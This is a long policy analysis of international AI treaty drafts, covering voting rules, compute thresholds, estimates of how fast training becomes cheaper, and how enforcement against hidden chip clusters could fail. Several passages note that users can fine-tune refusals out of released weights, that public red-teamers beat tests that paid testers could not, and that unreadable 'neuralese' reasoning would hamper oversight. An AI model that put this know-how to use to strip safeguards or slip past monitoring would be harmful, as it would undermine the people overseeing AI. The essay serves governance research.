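The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a possible remedy. Suppose a treaty has 60 members, 12 of which have companies that train models near the threshold. If all 60 vote, a two-thirds rule requires 40 votes, which the other 48 countries could supply on their own. Under a double majority, lowering the threshold would also require votes from at least seven of the 12 and at least 25 of the 48. Neither group could then impose a change on the other, whether it threatened the 12 countries' AI industries or the other 48's access to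 open models.

The United States and China would probably still insist on a veto over training limits, which affect their security most directly. They might accept a double majority for the release threshold, where other countries have the most at stake and a mistaken cut to the threshold is easiest to reverse. Urgent cuts could then take effect at once and stay in force until the wider membership voted, say within six months. Organising that vote would take longer than a call between the two governments, but the weights would stay private in the meantime.

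### Raising the threshold

A treaty also needs a way to relax its limits, or governments will be reluctant to sign and people will lose useful models for no reason. Raising a threshold calls for more caution than lowering it, at least for open release, but the MIRI draft applies the same procedure to both. Its emergency power also covers both, so a Director-General could raise the cutoff for thirty days on the ground that inaction posed a security risk, for example because a country outside the agreement was gaining a lead. About 3,900 H100s at their rated speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and the model would still exist after the higher limit lapsed. Inspectors could still refuse the run, but it would be safer to limit the emergency power to lowering thresholds.

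The technical body can also relax the limits without changing the threshold, by authorising larger training runs for purposes such as medicine. Either council member can veto such an exception. Permission to train a model for a particular purpose should not imply permission to release it openly, because people who download a medical model can retrain it for something else.

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether. One is a record of success over many years in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others are an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Miotti would let the agency lift the upper threshold if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it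 can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would thus judge its own competence, and the treaty doesn't provide for anyone to check that judgment.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews eight earlier treaties and agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. It finds that none of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. On termination, they mostly cover expiry dates and the withdrawal of single states, so drafters of an AI treaty have little precedent to follow.

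Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether countries can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have precedents. The conditions easiest to verify are often poor guides to risk. A fixed expiry date is clear but unrelated to whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing a large training run. A period without serious AI incidents is somewhat more informative, but it is weak evidence about models larger than those in use, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research and in society's defences tracks the risk best, but experts would have to judge it, and governments may not accept their judgment.

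Finke gives an example of how a test can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Even a system that passed this kind of test could still be misused if its weights were published, because users can train the refusals away. Evidence for raising a release threshold therefore has to show either that safeguards survive fine-tuning, or that the unprotected model could no longer do unacceptable harm, for example because vaccines and screening of DNA orders had improved enough.

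Finke recommends a five-year compute limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would need the signatories' consent. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. Requiring their consent prevents the organisation from imposing conditions that are much too strict or too lax, but it also means the limit ends by default, the reverse of MIRI's proposal. A government that wanted no limit could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to expire. This might be acceptable for training, where governments could still negotiate a replacement before anyone finished a dangerous model. It is a bad default for release, since companies could publish every model they had held back on the day the limit expired.

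Finke's suggestion of deferring the conditions still makes sense, because nobody can write good ones today. The treaty could create the organisation at the start and give it a deadline for proposing them, but keep the release limit in force until the members adopted its proposal. The members could vote after a public assessment by experts who don't work for the developers, using the same double majority as for cuts so that one country couldn't block the proposal forever.

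If the release clause used the presumption rule described earlier, raising the compute cutoff would matter much less. The developer of a large but harmless model could publish it once it passed the tests, whatever the cutoff. Raising the cutoff would only spare more developers from having to prove their models safe, and the technical body could justify it by showing that models just above the old cutoff had consistently passed. Relaxing the pass mark would allow more dangerous models to be published, so that decision should need the stronger evidence and the wider vote.

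## Measuring how fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A technical body that wants to revise a cutoff has to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. MIRI's figure, a threefold fall each year, traces back to a 2024 study of how well language models predict text. Later estimates range from 1.6-fold to about twentyfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP in about ten years at the slowest of these rates, or in about 18 months at the fastest.

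### What the rate measures

Researchers choose a test score and look for the smallest training run that reaches it in each successive year. If that run takes *C* FLOP now and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, reaching the same score will take *C* / *r*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, though better training data also contributes to it.

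*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, separates catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Later developers have an easier time because they know the capability is possible and can train on the first model's outputs. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the strongest models at the same compute. It is harder to measure because someone has to guess what older methods would have achieved at a scale nobody tried.

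Catch-up matters more directly for open release because it determines when a small developer can afford to train and publish a model as dangerous as one a large company keeps private. But progress at the frontier determines whether a training run just under the cutoff could produce an ability that no model has had before.

### The study behind the threefold figure

The MIRI draft cites an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 language models, but had enough information to use only about 231, dating from 2012 to 2023. The results measure how well each model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

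They started from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is roughly

*A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model of the same size. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the yearly gain in compute. The researchers tried about 90 versions of this equation and chose one that did well at predicting results they had held back.

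"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (range about 1.8 to 6.4), which people usually round to threefold. The progress was probably uneven. The transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since 2017, alone improved performance as much as using about 7.2 times more compute would have (range 3.3 to 45.7), which equals nearly two years of average progress.

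Ho and colleagues warn against extrapolating the trend over many years. It implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison within their data shows a gain that large. They also say their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. The study leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important.

### Newer estimates

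Most estimates that use newer models are higher. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess of about ten times a year, counting all training including post-training. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gave an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

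Scher used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. He took Epoch's compute estimates and each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. After considering other studies, he settled on about twentyfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. That is several times faster than the threefold figure MIRI used when explaining its cutoff. Scher helped write the MIRI draft and had previously believed the threefold figure.

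Other recent work supports lower rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost of running open models at a given benchmark score fell threefold each year. The cost of training may fall at a different rate. Training experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) imply that the compute needed falls 2.1-fold each year for large runs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure, 1.6-fold, which applies when the data and model size stay fixed.

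| Source | What it compares | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction in small experiments, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× | – |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 6× | 2× to 50× |
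| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up on ten benchmarks | 20× | 2× to 200× |

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same capability. Text prediction is a stable measure, but it misses most of what post-training adds. Mathematics and programming benchmarks capture that, but developers train for them, and the questions can leak into the training data. A critic of Scher's post argued that both problems make later models look more efficient than they are. But Scher and the critic were closer than this argument suggested. When Scher asked for a forecast, the critic's answer implied that the compute needed would fall thirteenfold over the following year, though the critic cautioned that this would still somewhat overstate real progress.

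The estimated rate also depends heavily on the starting model. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. The gap probably arose because xAI used far more compute than it needed. Treating it as a monthly trend would imply that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, each year. When Scher removed two models that critics suspected of this kind of waste, his average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

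The same problem affects comparisons that look reasonable. According to Epoch AI's data on open and closed models, training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open model released 15 months after GPT-4, took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and scored only slightly lower than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. This comparison implies that the compute needed fell about 22-fold a year. But comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took a similar amount of compute five years earlier, suggests a fall of only two- to fivefold a year.

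Better data may explain more of the trend than better algorithms do, as Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by pairing old and new model designs with old and new text collections. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data from a 2019 collection of web pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered collection from 2025. Most of the gain seemed to come from the data, though Patel and Han call that a naive interpretation of their result. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two effects, so their threefold rate includes both.

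Some of that data comes from other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Epoch tried to leave distilled models out of its main estimate, but Scher kept them in because developers will use existing models as teachers whenever they can. His choice is better for predicting when others can copy a capability, but it would overstate progress beyond the best existing model, because distillation reduces the compute needed for known capabilities without adding new ones.

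Post-training complicates the comparison further. Epoch estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from about ten times the training compute, but they also use more compute per answer. Scher checked his trend with two Chinese open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. However, it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers, partly offsetting the saving in training compute.

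### Whether small training runs benefit as much

Gundlach and colleagues found that a new method can save a different share of compute in a small run than in a large one, whereas a single yearly rate assumes the share is the same. They first removed modern components from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, mixtures of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised this factor to about 76, far less than 22,000.

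They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of accuracy, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

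Runs at 10²² FLOP, MIRI's lower threshold, also benefit, because they are a million times larger than the small runs in this comparison and almost as large as the ones that gained 3,360 times. Extending the trend between those two figures to larger runs suggests that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP gained about five times as much over the eleven years as a run of 10²² did. The yearly difference is modest, with gains of about 2.4 times a year at 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.1 times at 10²². The calculation is rough, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and the study does not cover post-training. Ho finds the work persuasive on the whole but describes its extrapolation as heroic.

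The finding matters more for what would happen under a cap on compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a few old inventions can look like a steady stream of new ones, because their advantage over earlier methods grows as developers use more compute. If a treaty stopped developers from using more compute, part of the measured progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

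*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows an extreme version of this in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. With *T* capped, better algorithms stop helping once *A* reaches *T*. But the paper also offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap they would look for methods that suit small ones, and might find them. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data. A slowdown under a cap is therefore plausible, but a treaty that depended on one would be taking a considerable risk.

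### How soon open models catch up

The lag between closed and open models shows how quickly a capability becomes available to download. In May 2026, for each day since January, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. The 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, which Özcan and colleagues cite, is out of date.

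The true lag is probably longer than four months, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are secret and companies sometimes don't release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. In hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest figure, from October, as 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

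Developers achieved these short lags with more compute than MIRI would allow. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, took 9.7 × 10²⁴. Another developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would have to wait for better methods to match these models. For K2.5, the wait would be about 1.6 years if the compute required fell threefold a year, or nine months if it fell tenfold. It could be longer if the leading companies kept their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers would still catch up eventually, as long as shared methods keep improving.

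Models that run on a single consumer machine take somewhat longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch found that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier (quoted in Longterm Wiki). Epoch warned that developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The lag appears similar in newer scores. The hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in February 2026, and Epoch's record of the frontier shows Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 eleven months earlier.

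Small models also take little compute to train. Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and Scher estimates that Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10²³. Both are below even MIRI's cutoff, so a treaty with that limit would not by itself stop anyone from training and publishing new models that people can run at home.

### What a fixed cutoff permits after four years

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log 100 / log *r* years to fall a hundredfold. When *r* is 3, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years, and under the MIRI draft nobody would inspect a run of that size. Over four years the requirement falls by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, so a run at a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

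| Fall per year | Years until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does now | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after four years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 9.8 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1× | 6.2 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | 2.0 | 10²⁸ |
| 20× | 1.5 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |

At the slowest rate, a training run at the cap would be equivalent to slightly more than Kimi K2.5's training compute. At the threefold rate, it would be equivalent to more than GPT-5's training compute, which Epoch tentatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the tenfold rate, it would be equivalent to twenty times the compute that Epoch tentatively attributes to Grok 4.

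The four-year figures for the two fastest rates are the least reliable. Those rates partly reflect student models learning from larger teacher models, and under a treaty no one would train new teacher models above the cap. Student models could quickly approach the level of the best existing models, but further progress would have to come from new methods and data. All the rates come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing their training compute, so they may be too high for a world in which compute stopped growing.

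Automating AI research could make the compute needed for a capability fall faster. Ho expects compute shortages to limit how much AI systems could speed up their own development, but he gives about a 15% chance that such automation would bring a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year. At that pace, the compute needed for a capability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in less than five months. In Epoch's simulations, its index could detect even a doubling of the usual pace within two to three months if enough new models had benchmark scores.

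## Deciding whether the threshold should fall over time

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a treaty with a fixed cutoff permits more capable models every year. The obvious correction is to lower the cutoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* proposed this in March 2023, before any of the draft treaties appeared. It called for a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as training became more efficient.

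Repeatedly lowering the limit on training compute could work for a few years, but each cut makes the limit harder to enforce, and within about four years it could apply to training that fits on a single chip. Drafters of a release clause can avoid much of this problem because they can test the finished model instead of relying on a count of the compute used to train it.

### The argument for lowering it

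The argument has three premises:

1. The purpose of the rule is to limit what models can do.
2. The rule uses training compute as a stand-in for what they can do.
3. Each year, developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

A fixed threshold therefore limits capability less and less over time. Concluding that the threshold should fall also requires assuming that the tolerable level of capability stays the same and that a lower threshold is the best way to hold models to that level.

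The premise about purpose is true of a ban on dangerous models, but not of every compute threshold. Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, so it has to rise as developers train larger models. So a negotiator who cites European practice as an argument against yearly cuts may be comparing rules with different aims.

The weakest premise is that compute stands in for capability. In the earlier distillation example, a student model took only 4.2 × 10²² FLOP to train because it learned from a much larger teacher. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and fell threefold each year would take almost three years to cover that student. In the meantime, it would forbid weaker models that developers had trained from scratch. Yearly cuts correct for the average improvement in methods, but they do little about models that are far more capable than their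 compute suggests.

The compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, although estimates of the rate run from 1.6-fold to twentyfold a year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of this trend. Everyone gets a better model for the same investment (the "performance effect"), and more people can afford a model of a given quality (the "access effect"). Lowering the threshold counters the performance effect, at least for developers who obey it. It also makes the newly affordable models illegal, but they stay just as affordable, so enforcement becomes the main difficulty.

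### Five possible responses

Drafters can lower the threshold on a schedule, lower it when tests show progress, or set it low enough at the start to leave a margin. They can also try to stop the progress, or replace the numerical threshold with a capability test.

| Response | If methods improve faster than expected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled yearly cut | The cap still loosens, but more slowly than a fixed one | Forbids harmless training if methods improve slowly |
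| Cut after measured progress | The cap catches up after a delay | Needs good tests and honest developers |
| Fixed number with a margin | The margin runs out early | Forbids harmless models from the start |
| Ban on efficiency research | The ban has failed, and the cap loosens | Restricts science and speech |
| Capability test | The limit still holds, if the test is good | Works only once a model exists |

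The large advantage of a schedule is that the threshold falls even if governments cannot agree on anything, but someone has to guess the rate in advance. Suppose a treaty cuts a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP threefold each year. If the compute needed to reach a given capability actually falls tenfold each year, then after four years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so the cap would in effect have loosened more than a hundredfold. If the compute needed falls only 1.6-fold each year, a run at the cap would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP today, and the treaty would forbid models far weaker than those it was meant to stop.

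Drafters could avoid the guess by tying the cutoff to measurements. They could choose a reference model and provide that the cutoff falls by two-thirds when a lawful training run matches that model's scores with a third of its compute. The MIRI draft provides for tests of lawfully trained models, which could supply the evidence.

But if testing and deciding take six months and the compute needed falls tenfold a year, that requirement will have fallen by another factor of three before the cut takes effect. Anthropic's framework calls for a government agency to review its criteria at least once a year. If compute needs fall that fast, the threshold could be ten times too high just before each review. Developers might also hold back their best methods from monitored runs, because an impressive result could lower their own cap. Combining scheduled cuts with measurement seems better than using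 either alone. The treaty could schedule a moderate yearly cut and let the technical body propose a larger or smaller one when it has evidence.

A fixed threshold with a safety margin needs no further decisions, but the margin does not last long. A tenfold margin lasts about two years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and one year if it falls tenfold. To last ten years at the threefold rate, the margin would have to be about 59,000-fold. Applied to 10²⁴ FLOP, that margin gives a cap of 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would reach in twelve hours. An agreement meant to last for decades cannot rely on a margin alone, so the MIRI draft adds a ban on research.

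### Banning the research that makes training cheaper

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would greatly cut the compute needed for general-purpose systems. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the training cap meaningful. AI improves through more compute and better algorithms, so a treaty that limits only compute lets progress continue through algorithms.

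Scher and colleagues give three reasons. First, if the compute needed keeps falling threefold each year, so will the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps, as it did with the transformer. A jump might give governments almost no warning that the agreement was failing, whereas a steady trend would give them plenty. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need so much less compute than current methods that the FLOP limits would hardly matter.

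Slowing research can do much more than lowering the threshold. If a research ban reduced the yearly fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, a hundredfold fall would take 25 years instead of about four. The 1.2 is illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of what a ban would achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans as a question for future work.

The ban is easier to enforce if fewer people have to obey it. Measures suggested in Article IX include interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could plausibly track a group that size. It would be much harder to track the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences,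 or the millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach unnoticed.

The boundary of the ban is also hard to draw. Better training data probably explains much of the recent progress, and the draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. But the draft also encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, where researchers routinely improve their data. Some of what they learn would carry over to general-purpose models. The technical body would have to rule on many such cases, and a cautious body could restrict a lot of useful work.

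A ban on AI research would also restrict free speech. The draft cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would affect many more people than the nuclear rules do, and far more of the relevant knowledge is already public.

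Still, a drafter who wants to stop superintelligence for decades will find it hard to avoid some limit on research. Without one, the training cap either loosens or falls until nobody can enforce it. A research ban has major drawbacks, and it is much less necessary for a drafter who only wants to keep dangerous weights from being published.

### AI 2040: Plan A's attempt to slow research by publishing it

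Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it lets training compute grow. Its governments steer companies towards getting most of their improvement from larger training runs because, as an author explains in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects but compute does not. A larger run in an audited data centre helps only people with access to that data centre, while a better algorithm also helps anyone with hidden chips. Under this plan, a compute limit would rise over time.

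In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo says that the plan's first principle is to buy time, with progress every year but no "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research at a rate nobody can manage. The main tool is direct regulation of algorithmic progress by the United States and China. Transparency is meant to help by giving companies less reason to race for new algorithms. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a company's main advantage over its competitors today is its secret algorithms. If every company had to publish its algorithms immediately, a new discovery would give no lasting advantage.

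The plan's example is "neuralese", a kind of AI reasoning that people cannot read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid it, because readable reasoning helps them notice when a model is misbehaving. But each company has an incentive to investigate it in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, each company would immediately see a competitor's attempt and would have to share any advantage from its own.

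Publishing the research also means that more algorithmic progress leaks to outsiders. The plan's very rough estimate is that about 67% would leak under full transparency, compared with about 47% if researchers work inside a secure area that they can leave, and about 14% if they cannot leave or send out any information. The AI Futures Project accepts the higher leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

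Transparency alone probably wouldn't slow research. Open publication has driven much of the field's progress. For example, Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Google's competitors built their products on it. Openness reduces the reward for making a discovery, but it also lets researchers build on each other's discoveries. A head start of a few months might be reward enough anyway. Slowing research would therefore depend mainly on the direct limits, and transparency would make it easier to see who was breaking them.

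*Additional research for Plan A* reports a different objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. He calls the plan's growing stock of chips "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly turn all of it to the research they had been holding back. The follow-up suggests a variant that limits compute more and algorithms less, and says it would be easier to enforce. The variant's compute limit would need to account for better algorithms, so its drafters would again have to decide whether to lower the limit over time.

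### Whether anyone could enforce a lower number

The main objection to lowering the threshold over time is that violations become easier to hide. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined the threshold at which each enforcement method stops working, which they call its "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing violations at sites that inspectors already monitor, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere.

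Monitoring known sites continues to work well as the threshold falls. Inspectors watch each chip individually, so the number of chips a violation needs matters less, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the whole site. Monitoring becomes more expensive because more organisations can break the rules.

Tracking new chips also remains fairly effective, because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But as the threshold falls, a thief needs to steal fewer chips in transit to do something dangerous. A small secret chip factory might eventually become useful too, though it would be easier to find than the computing sites it supplied.

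Finding hidden chips is the task that fails, and it is already unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and the outdoor equipment for 100 resembles the packaged air-conditioning units on 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the size of a 10,000-chip site, and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are little better for finding small sites, because 100 chips use about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

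Sales records help more. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them, but has located the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. If 1% of those were in one place and as fast as H100s, they could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at 40% of their rated speed. A cap at that level therefore depends on finding hidden chips from the first day, and each time it is lowered, more hidden sites would be large enough to break it.

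If governments succeed in tracking new chips, the hidden stock cannot grow, and since AI chips typically last only a few years, a treaty might outlast most of the hidden ones. But if the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall by a factor of 81 in four years. Unless nearly all the hidden chips had stopped working by then, the danger from them would have increased.

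Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether enforcement is technically possible. They left out legal obstacles, consumer graphics chips and what happens after inspectors find a violation, and they say they did not investigate deliberate concealment in much depth. Most of these factors probably make enforcement harder in practice.

### What 16 chips can do

Some of the chips that matter are not hidden at all, because the MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of their rated speed, they perform

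16 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. They would need five years to reach a cap of 10²⁴. If the cap fell threefold each year, it would reach 2 × 10²³ after about eighteen months, and from then on 16 chips could exceed it with a one-year run.

| Years after the start | Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
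| 0 | 10²⁴ | 80 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 27 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 1 | 3 weeks |

Scher and colleagues give two years for the same run, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. On that assumption, after less than eight months a falling cap would be low enough for a one-year run to reach.

The technical body could also lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 chips as a possibility. At the threefold rate, halving the limit gains less than eight months. They chose 16 chips partly because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find, which leaves little room for further cuts.

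After that, the rules would have to cover ordinary computers. Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble secretly. But if methods improved threefold a year for four years, the same model would need only about one device in a thousand. Linking that many devices would still be very difficult, and Alexander notes that the largest training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Still, whether regulators can safely ignore consumer devices also depends on algorithmic progress staying slow.

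There is still a good case for lowering the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP. After eighteen months, the owner of 16 chips could train the same model in a year whether or not the cap had fallen. If the cap stayed fixed, that run would be well under it, though it would still need approval. But a large company could lawfully use the full 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. A lower cap would at least restrain the companies whose chips inspectors can see, and those companies could otherwise train the most capable models.

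Cuts to the threshold should stop at some point. For the MIRI draft, a natural stopping point is around 2 × 10²³ FLOP, because clusters that people are allowed to keep unmonitored could perform training runs of about that size. Cuts below that would mainly constrain people willing to obey, unless inspectors started searching much smaller premises. A FLOP limit can hold capability down only for a limited time, and governments that want more time would have to limit research or the supply of chips.

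### Why a ban on publication is different

An open release is easier to detect than a secret training run, which leaves few traces. The release is public by definition, so the regulator can download the weights like anyone else and does not need to find the chips that produced them, whether the developer used 16 or 16,000.

The regulator could not prove that the model broke a FLOP limit, because the model file shows how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on. By fine-tuning and testing a copy, however, the regulator can establish what the model does. This is a strong reason to define a release ban by capability. A capability limit also doesn't need to fall as training becomes more efficient, because a model that helps a novice make a weapon fails the test however little compute was used to train it.

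Because the regulator sees the release too late, other people have copies by the time testers have a result. The regulator can then only punish the publisher, get the file removed from the main download sites and warn the people responsible for defences.

Punishment should nevertheless deter most of the developers who currently matter. Companies and universities publish models to win customers or recognition, so they publish under their own names. An anonymous publisher with 16 chips gives up those benefits and is much harder to deter. A release ban doesn't affect someone who wants to use a dangerous model privately, because that person has no reason to publish it.

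A release clause still needs compute figures to determine which models to test for danger before publication. Under the rule proposed earlier, models above a cutoff are presumed dangerous, and developers must give notice before releasing any model above a lower floor. If these figures never changed, increasingly capable models would escape scrutiny. Lowering them burdens developers less than lowering a cap on training, because a developer who is newly covered has to notify the regulator or have the model tested, and can still publish if it passes.

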